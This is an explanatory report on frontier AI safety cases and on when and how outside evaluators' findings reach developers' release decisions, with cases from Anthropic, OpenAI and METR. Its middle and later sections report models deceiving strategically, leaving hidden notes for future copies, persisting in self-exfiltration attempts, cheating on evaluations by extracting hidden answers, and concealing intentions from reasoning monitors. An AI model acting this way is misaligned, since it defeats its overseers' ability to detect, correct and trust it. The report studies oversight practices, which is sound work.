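# When and how outside red-team findings are heard against an AI developer's safety case

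## Safety cases, outside red teams and who decides

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, a company usually tests whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it might act against the people who run it. The company then publishes some account of the risk. People outside the company also test the models and read these accounts, and sometimes they find evidence against release. What happens next depends mostly on who hears the finding and what that person has the power to do.

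A company's formal account of its system's safety is called a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, and other industries followed after accidents cast doubt on the earlier approach, in which manufacturers followed fixed design rules. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases improve safety, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics see them as a source of false assurance.

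### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to offer a hypothetical model, Larch, through its website, but worries that Larch might help amateurs break into computer networks. A very short safety case could run as follows.

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months after release, Larch will not enable a person without hacking skills to break into a company's network. |
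| Argument | A break-in takes several steps. Larch fails at simplified versions of those steps, and a model that fails at the simplified versions cannot carry a novice through the real ones. |
| Evidence | Larch solved 2 of 40 practice tasks, even after engineers had trained it on worked solutions. |
| Assumptions | People can reach Larch only through the website. Nobody steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No add-on software makes it much more capable within the six months. |

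Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this pattern an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the harm. It begins with a red team, people who look for flaws in a system or in the argument for its safety. The red team lists strategies an attacker might try and designs practice tasks that a model would have to master before it could carry them out. The developer then has to show that the model fails those tasks even after further training on them, that this training brings out what the model can do, and that the model will stay incapable for as long as the case applies. The developer also has to show that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers, which Clymer and colleagues think could be difficult, since no red team will consider every strategy. For more capable models, they describe other arguments: that safeguards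 would stop the system from doing harm, that it behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

The Larch case also lacks a definition of "safe enough", which a full safety case includes. Its wording, "will not enable", doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people.

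An adverse finding is a test result or a flaw in reasoning that weakens a claim in the safety case. An outside evaluator is a person or body, not on the developer's staff, that tests a model or reviews the developer's argument. An adverse finding may show that a premise is false. For example, an outside evaluator might repeat the Larch test and find that the testing software cut off half the attempts too early. Once the fault is fixed, Larch solves 19 of the 40 tasks, so the evidence was wrong as stated. A theft of the weights would also make one of the assumptions false.

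Alternatively, the score of 2 in 40 may be correct but the inference from it weak. Perhaps Larch had ten minutes for each task and worked alone, whereas a novice with a free weekend could paste in error messages and ask again. The claim might still be true, but the test is much weaker evidence for it than the developer supposed.

An evaluator can also challenge the conclusion directly with a counterexample. For example, three of twelve people with no hacking skills might use the public website to break into a replica of a company network. The conclusion would then look false, even if nobody could yet say which step of the argument failed. The developer may reply that the replica was unrealistically easy to break into, so the evaluator also has to defend the counterexample's premises.

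The repair depends on the kind of finding. If a test was faulty, the developer can rerun it, and the claim still holds if the corrected score is also low. If there is a gap in the inference, the developer needs a different test or a narrower claim. After three successful break-ins, the developer has to change Larch, its safeguards or the terms of its release, unless it can discredit the experiment.

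Valid red-team findings often, but not always, leave a safety case's conclusion intact. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published both kinds of findings about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk had been low but disputed whether the models were still below an early warning threshold.

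### What developers publish instead

Few published documents contain all the parts in the table. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing their tests and the results. The card includes the evidence, but readers may have to reconstruct the argument for why those results make the model safe enough to release.

A risk report, a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models, is in practice the nearest thing to a safety case. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whereas it publishes system cards with new models. It commits to describing in each risk report the specific ways its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards in place, and its reasoning from all of this to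 an overall level of risk.

The conclusion of a risk report can differ from that of a safety case. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it leaves room for an argument from marginal risk, which compares the danger its own models add with the danger other companies' models pose anyway. The company could therefore acknowledge a significant absolute risk and still go ahead. If an outside evaluator proved that the absolute risk was higher than stated, that would be a serious adverse finding, but it might not affect the comparison behind the decision.

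A safety case also requires more than compliance with a company's own framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds and prescribe safeguards for models that cross them. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer who shows that a model stays below every threshold must also justify the thresholds, by explaining why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk.

The shortage exists partly because nobody knows how to write some of the arguments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either.

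Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, also criticize the research templates. In one template for cyber risk, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no argument to connect them. Their larger criticism is that the AI literature concentrates on the moment of deployment and treats a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. Safety engineers build up a safety case from the start of a design until the system's retirement, and an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout that period, with testing only one part of the process. They warn that the AI approach can slide into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. If they are right, such cases are also unusually vulnerable to outside testing, because when a claim rests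 mainly on the developer having found no problems, an outsider who finds one removes most of its support.

### Four kinds of outside work

**Testing the model** is the most familiar kind. An evaluator may rerun the developer's own tests, apply new ones, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. This work can uncover false evidence, and it is the most direct way to produce a counterexample. It does not always need the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. A failed attack proves little, however, because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and patience. Red-team findings can also support the developer's side, and Buhl and colleagues include a report by external red-teamers among the evidence that a developer might put into its own safety case.

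**Reviewing the developer's methods** means checking, without rerunning the tests, whether they measure what the developer thinks they measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model looks for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. A reviewer would ask whether success there reflects real offensive ability or just skill at puzzles. METR's *Featured Research* includes a review of this kind for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The Forum concedes that such a review cannot catch errors in how the tests ran. In the Larch example, a methods reviewer would probably object to the ten-minute limit but would miss the software that cut attempts short.

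**Reviewing the written argument** means tracing the reasoning in the developer's document from evidence to conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers commonly find: developers treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, select favorable data, argue in circles, or underestimate what an attacker could do with simple techniques. The reviewer may see little beyond the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. A document describes safeguards as their designers intended them, so a reviewer with only the document cannot tell whether the safeguards work that way in practice.

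**Building an independent assessment** reverses the order of work. The evaluator chooses which dangers to examine, gathers evidence and reaches its own view of the risk, whatever the developer has argued. METR drew this distinction itself in 2025, after reviewing a pilot report by Anthropic on the danger of sabotage by its models. Anthropic had supplied the evidence and the arguments and METR had criticised them; in what METR calls a holistic assessment, it would build up a case for risk, or for safety, independently. (The Forum uses "holistic review" for the criticism of a developer's argument, so the word "holistic" alone does not tell a reader which of the two took place.)

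An independent assessment can cover dangers that a developer's own argument leaves out, which someone reviewing that argument may never consider. But it requires much more inside information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. In the same month, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for evidence may also soften what it writes. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment across several companies, METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out an unflattering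 claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

### Who hears a finding, and who decides

An adverse finding can go to the developer's safety staff, its executives, its board, a regulator or the public, and these audiences have very different powers.

The safety staff are usually best placed to understand an outside red team's finding. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. These experts can repeat a test or rewrite a weak passage, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, make "the ultimate determination" under that policy on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or further development. They receive the report together with the internal feedback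 and any available outside feedback.

The two executives normally approve a report before sending it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The policy does not require them to include outside feedback, so an evaluator's objection could go no further than the executives unless someone publishes or forwards it. The board and the Trust must both approve the report only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. The Trust can also request an outside review. Otherwise the policy requires one only if the model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

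Regulators are a growing audience for developers' safety arguments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's safety practices line up with Californian and European rules. In other industries, a regulator sometimes both reviews the safety case and makes the decision, so an adverse finding goes to a body that is independent of the developer and can refuse permission.

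The public has no veto, but its opinion matters to companies that depend on customers and recruits. Anthropic says it wants outside reviewers' judgments to carry significant weight with the public and with its employees. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report and could object if the published version misled readers.

In most current practice, the developer both writes the safety case and decides on release. Anthropic's rules work this way, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that among its members, too, internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" the company's own processes. An adverse outside finding is therefore advice, which the developer may reject. Clymer and colleagues propose that companies and regulators also weigh a risk case, a structured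 argument that the system is dangerous. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties determine whose safety arguments are adequate, which it says would probably be the best arrangement for the industry, but for now its own executives make that determination.

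## When an outside finding can reach the decision

A developer who is free to reject an outside finding is more likely to act on it when the fix takes little work. Suppose an evaluator discovers that Larch, the hypothetical model from the first section, helps with break-ins whenever a user claims to be a security consultant. Halfway through training, the developer can add examples that teach Larch to refuse. A week before launch, the same fix requires more training, a repeat of every test the training might have affected, and a new launch date. After launch, the developer has to change a model that customers have already built products on.

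An outside finding can arrive during training, before employees start to use the model, before the developer drafts its safety case, between the draft and the release, or between the release and the publication of the case. These stages can overlap, since a company may use a model internally while outsiders are still testing it. Early findings are limited because they concern a version of the model that the developer won't release. But by the time outsiders can test the final version, the developer has usually set a release date.

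### During training

Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot (a copy from partway through training). According to Apollo's summary, which Anthropic published in its Claude 4 system card, the snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised Anthropic against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

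Anthropic accepted most of this. Its staff had seen similar behavior, and they thought it happened largely, though not entirely, because the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. They had not yet corrected this fault. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and in none did it use an ordinary prompt that asked for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to judge the absolute level of risk. But it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, highly concerning.

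Two days after Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May, Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice, which it had found in the system card. Anthropic had released a later version than the one Apollo warned about, so strictly speaking it did not override the advice. Nobody can tell from the card whether Apollo would have objected to the later version too. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from the same tests on the final model, but it believed, from similar scenarios in its own automated audit, that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. An outsider found the fault, but the only public evidence that the repair had worked came from the developer. Repeating Apollo's tests would have provided much better evidence and might have uncovered problems that the first round missed, since testers have little chance to notice subtler faults in a model that obeys almost any harmful instruction.

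A finding can come too late even when it is made during training. Anthropic's staff found that once Opus 4 believed it had started copying itself out of the company's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a specific remedy only "very late in training", so the behavior largely survived into the released model. The company accepted this because its models rarely started such attempts and its security should stop any they made. In effect, the argument for safety now relied more on security than on the model's behavior.

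By the autumn of 2025 Anthropic had partly addressed the problem of outdated snapshots. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, according to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Anthropic, which still did the checking itself, could then try to reproduce those findings on both the snapshots and the final version.

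Stopping the training run is the most expensive response, and Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two narrow circumstances. The first is that it has built, or is about to build, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay both development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar commitment if every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections lag behind. In any other situation the company can choose whether to pause, so an adverse finding would have the most force when Anthropic was clearly ahead of its rivals.

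A safety case for a training run would also differ from one for a release. The developer would have to argue about abilities the model does not yet have, using tests of unfinished versions, trends from earlier models and the laboratory's security. An outside evaluator who sees only nearly finished models could challenge very little of that argument.

### Before internal use

Staff usually get a new model before the public does, and a model that writes code inside the company could do damage there even if it is never sold. In January 2025, the evaluator METR published an argument, listed in its *Updates*, that testing before public deployment is therefore an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

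The Future of Life Institute asked developers how long outsiders could test their 2025 models and whether that testing ended before staff used the models widely.

| Model | Longest continuous access for an outside evaluator before release | When outside testing ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | After broad internal use began |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Not given |
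| Grok 4 (xAI) | Over 5 weeks | Before broad internal use |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | Not given | Before broad internal use, for tests of scheming, situational awareness and cyberattack |

Most of these answers come from the companies themselves. A final result from GPT-5's outside testers would have come too late to affect OpenAI's decision to let its staff use the model widely. xAI reported the safer order but did not name its evaluators, so nobody else can ask them what they found.

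At this stage a developer can limit which employees use the model, keep it away from sensitive systems or watch it more closely. These measures slow the company's own research but don't affect customers. The most important evidence is also different, because a safety case for internal use may depend on the claim that the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Outsiders can test that monitoring before a particular model exists. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. In the first, which it published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and found other vulnerabilities. Repairing a monitor also protects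 the company against every later model it watches.

Anthropic's policy deals with internal use partly after the fact. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. Its next regular risk report must also explain how it decided to use such models between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of new information. An outside finding could therefore make a past decision look unreasonable and influence the next one, but staff would already have been using the model for weeks or months.

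### Before the developer drafts its case

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI let outsiders criticize an experiment before it had produced its main results. The company was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and train further, including for harmful purposes. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after such a release. It therefore planned to train the model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It would then check whether the resulting model reached "High" capability, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy.

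OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticize the method: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial on an older model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company wanted its methods reviewed because few organizations outside the major laboratories could run such experiments themselves.

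The terms of the review limited how much work a criticism could require. METR (2025) reported that a recommendation had to bear on catastrophic risk, had to improve the search for dangerous abilities or add a test, and had to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A flaw that took two months of laboratory work to investigate would have been out of scope, however serious. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights. The exercise also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published its own version.

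Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a large part of the argument that these models fell short of "High" depended on that test. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability and for training data closer to its questions, so that the model had a fair chance of doing well.

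The old version of ProtocolQA had overstated what models could do, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data and built a new test from procedures that are not available online. Every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent on the corrected ProtocolQA and below 36.4 percent on the new test, the threshold OpenAI had set from the performance of the stronger human experts. The criticism did not change the conclusion, but it arrived before the main experiments and so could improve the evidence for it.

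OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers called urgent. It gave its reasons for refusing the other three:

- A reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High" because it captures real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests did not, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
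- OpenAI also declined to calculate how much an attacker might gain by using gpt-oss for questions that its closed models refuse. Its closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions it used for testing, so it thought the comparison would reveal little.

By OpenAI's count it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, whereas METR credited it with eight and regarded another as only partly addressed. (The two organizations must also have grouped the recommendations differently. If METR made 17 of the 22, including six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made five recommendations, six of them urgent.)

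The partly addressed recommendation was probably the most important. METR had asked what result would lead OpenAI to classify a model as "High". OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process", and later that it had pre-registered thresholds for biology, but it did not share them. Without knowing the threshold, an outsider can show that a score is wrong but can't show that the correct score refutes the claim. Publishing a threshold would also have been a lasting commitment, since critics could have held OpenAI to it at every later release, whereas a new dataset takes a few days of work.

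OpenAI published the model card on 5 August 2025, and METR published its own summary 79 days later, on 23 October. OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, had received the recommendations before the release, so the decision-makers did not need to wait for the summary. But until it appeared, anyone else deciding whether to trust the downloadable model had only OpenAI's account of how the review had gone.

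### Between draft and release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organizations test early versions of its models before release. Some testers also receive versions with fewer safeguards, or can read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may show that a model is deliberately underperforming. Time is often the tightest constraint for these testers. Sato, who works at METR, said METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model a week later.

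In six or seven days a developer can correct its system card, tighten a filter or hold back a risky feature, but it could hardly retrain the model and repeat the tests without postponing the launch. A serious finding at this point therefore forces the developer to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model with a known problem, and the people deciding have customers and competitors to consider.

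A finding can also go out of date before the release because other companies release new models. SecureBio had tested the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss and found that it generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began. That counted against OpenAI's claim that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two new open models, came out. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss, found them competitive, and kept the claim. This was a reasonable use of new evidence, but OpenAI, not SecureBio, made the final comparison.

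The final version is not always easier to assess. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with access to the version meant for release and to what it called a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

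The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours. If METR threw out those attempts, it was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but the developer supplied part of the evidence for it when METR's own measurement failed.

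METR also found the model's bad behavior somewhat reassuring, because the cheating was easy to see and OpenAI had detected and disclosed other incidents, so worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. A future model that behaved much better might worry METR more, since it could have learned to hide bad behavior from the company's monitoring. METR judged this possibility "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

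Embedding outside evaluators in the company, as Anthropic did with six METR employees in October 2026, is one way to provide that access. They could look at monitoring records while a model is still in training, rather than waiting for a nearly finished version a few weeks before launch. Their findings could therefore come when problems are easiest to fix. However, the evaluators get no vote on the release, and they can stay only as long as the developer wants them there.

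### Between release and publication of the case

A developer can release a model before publishing the full argument for its safety. Anthropic's risk reports do not follow its release schedule, and each may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Reports can be six months apart, so a model released just after the cut-off could go about seven months without a report that covers it. However, a public model requires its own analysis if it is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed. Until a model's risks are analyzed, an outside evaluator may have a system card to criticize but no overall risk assessment.

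When Anthropic submits a risk report for formal external review, the reviewers also receive it late, after the two executives who decide have approved it. Anthropic has a week after the report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to send it to the reviewers, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. A review that meets both deadlines could therefore appear 37 days after the board received the report, and longer after the executives approved it.

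Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may make this a requirement. Meeting that deadline would not by itself ensure that a review is finished before the two executives decide. For now, outside findings can reach the executives before their decision mainly through the informal feedback that Anthropic usually seeks on a draft. The formal review is more likely to influence the next report or the safeguards on models already in use. METR's two published reviews of the August 2026 report, for instance, appeared on 20 October and 5 November.

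The formal review is also rarely compulsory. When GovAI analyzed version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, the only trigger was a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model. That is still the only automatic trigger in version 3.4, which took effect in July. But since version 3.2, of 29 April, the Trust can request a review, which Anthropic must then carry out. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. A review it requests may be private, so the public might never learn of an adverse finding.

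Both conditions for the automatic trigger depend on judgments made within Anthropic's governance. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the overall pace of AI progress. But a model could pose serious risks well before it could replace the whole research staff. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each judge alone that the redactions go too far, so an executive who disagreed could not block that judgment.

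Anthropic has written down when a review must happen and when it is due. In November 2025, OpenAI described the kinds of outside testing it commissions and gave examples from several launches, but it set no conditions that would make testing compulsory and no deadline for the results. At Google DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods and handed over their data and analyses. The company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports before the findings reached the people deciding on release.

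## How a cooperative review proceeds, from first draft to published objections

In a cooperative review, the evaluator and the developer exchange drafts, questions and answers, but the developer still makes the decisions. METR has described three such reviews of Anthropic's reports in detail. A pilot in 2025 examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Two reviews in 2026 examined Claude Opus 4.6, one for sabotage and the other for whether the model could automate scientific research. Anthropic defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes code for the company might leave a hidden way in for a future model.

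All three reviews began after customers had the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The numbers in brackets are days since the release of the model under review.

| Step | Pilot on Opus 4 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Section on automated research, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares material and the review begins | 20 August 2025 (90) | 11 February 2026 (6) | 6 March 2026 (29) |
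| METR shares its objections | Several rounds | Draft review, 25 February (20) | List, 25 March (48); draft review, 14 April (68) |
| Last version of the report that METR reviews | 26 October (157) | 3 March (26) | Text as of 27 April, plus expected changes (81) |
| METR publishes | 28 October (159) | 12 March (35) | 8 May (92) |

No release depended on the pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented it as practice for obligations that might come later under the company's policy. The third review took 63 days, although METR examined only one section of a longer risk report. By then Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered.

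### What METR saw and how it checked it

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the pilot report, including the passages it planned to redact. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel but could not, at first, discuss the material with most of their colleagues. Anthropic soon shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team as well. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about the early snapshot of Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against deploying. METR saw sample data from tests of the model's behavior and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model fell below its "ASL-4" threshold for autonomy.

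To guard against omissions, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption, and briefly explain. METR had used a similar list in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Among the ten assumptions were these:

- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
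- The model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about, such as a notepad shared between many copies.
- At no point in training had anyone seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and monitoring that should have detected this was running.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance out of the model that Anthropic had seen.

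A checklist makes it harder to leave something out by accident. A developer might forget to mention a shared notepad in a long report, but it can hardly confirm in writing that there isn't one without asking the people who would know. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read Anthropic's answers so that they could object to any errors. But METR could not publish the answers or even reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

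To check for misrepresentation, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them, or other employees, privately. This is a good design because people who haven't read the official answers can't repeat them. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence because one employee is unlikely to know every detail of how a model was trained, tested and monitored.

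METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, and could check some of the answers much better than others. It received evidence on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and on a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. METR also asked how much more training Opus 4 had received than earlier models, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. The last subject was how training might have affected the model's written reasoning.

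In 2026, METR worked mainly from documents and correspondence. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document about its evidence. METR's accounts of these two reviews mention no checklist or employee interviews. Its own measurements of Opus 4.6 gave it some independence, but for anything that happened inside the company, it depended on what Anthropic chose to share.

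### A wrong answer about training

Developers read a model's step-by-step reasoning, or have another program read it, to look for signs of bad intentions. The method works only if the model has no incentive to keep its intentions out of the text. If trainers penalize a model whenever it writes "I'll fake this result", the model may stop faking results, or it may keep faking them without writing it down.

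In its answers to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged both Opus 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning.

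The mistake seems to have been honest. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, an outside commentary, quotes Anthropic's explanation that internal miscommunications "became clear only in response to questions from METR". An internal team was reviewing the same report at the time, so METR's questions uncovered something that Anthropic's own review had not. But METR couldn't have found the answer alone, because only Anthropic could investigate how it had trained the model.

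The correction weakened one of the report's three main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. Anthropic had argued that a model with a secret motive would have shown some sign of it in its reasoning or behavior. METR objected that a model might learn to leave bad goals out of its reasoning without writing down a plan to do so, especially after training of this kind. METR still thought significant sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The same correction might have changed the conclusion for a much more capable model.

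Anthropic wrote that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it credited METR with speeding up some of the changes. It could not undo the training of Opus 4, which customers had been using for three months when the review began. The problem may also have continued. A later critique, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning), says that such incidents make it harder to tell whether current models misbehave on purpose, and that future models trained on their reasoning could inherit the habit of concealment. If this is right, METR's question led Anthropic to correct its statement about its training but did not fix the process that had gone wrong. The critique also notes that Anthropic's risk report no longer relied much on reading models' reasoning,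 which limits the damage to the company's argument.

### Counting the objections that disappeared

METR labels its objections by how much they matter to the developer's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably affect that conclusion. None of the three published reviews contains a critical issue.

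| Review | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | 4 minor, 5 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |

METR gives the totals for the pilot, and the 2026 totals are a count of the objections it lists. The earlier version of the pilot review was a private draft, but METR published both versions of the other two reviews.

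The pilot's figures understate how much changed. Some of the final 12 objections were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic also dealt with some criticisms in conversation or in other written messages. METR published no list of the objections it dropped, so readers cannot identify them, though they know that at least three were significant.

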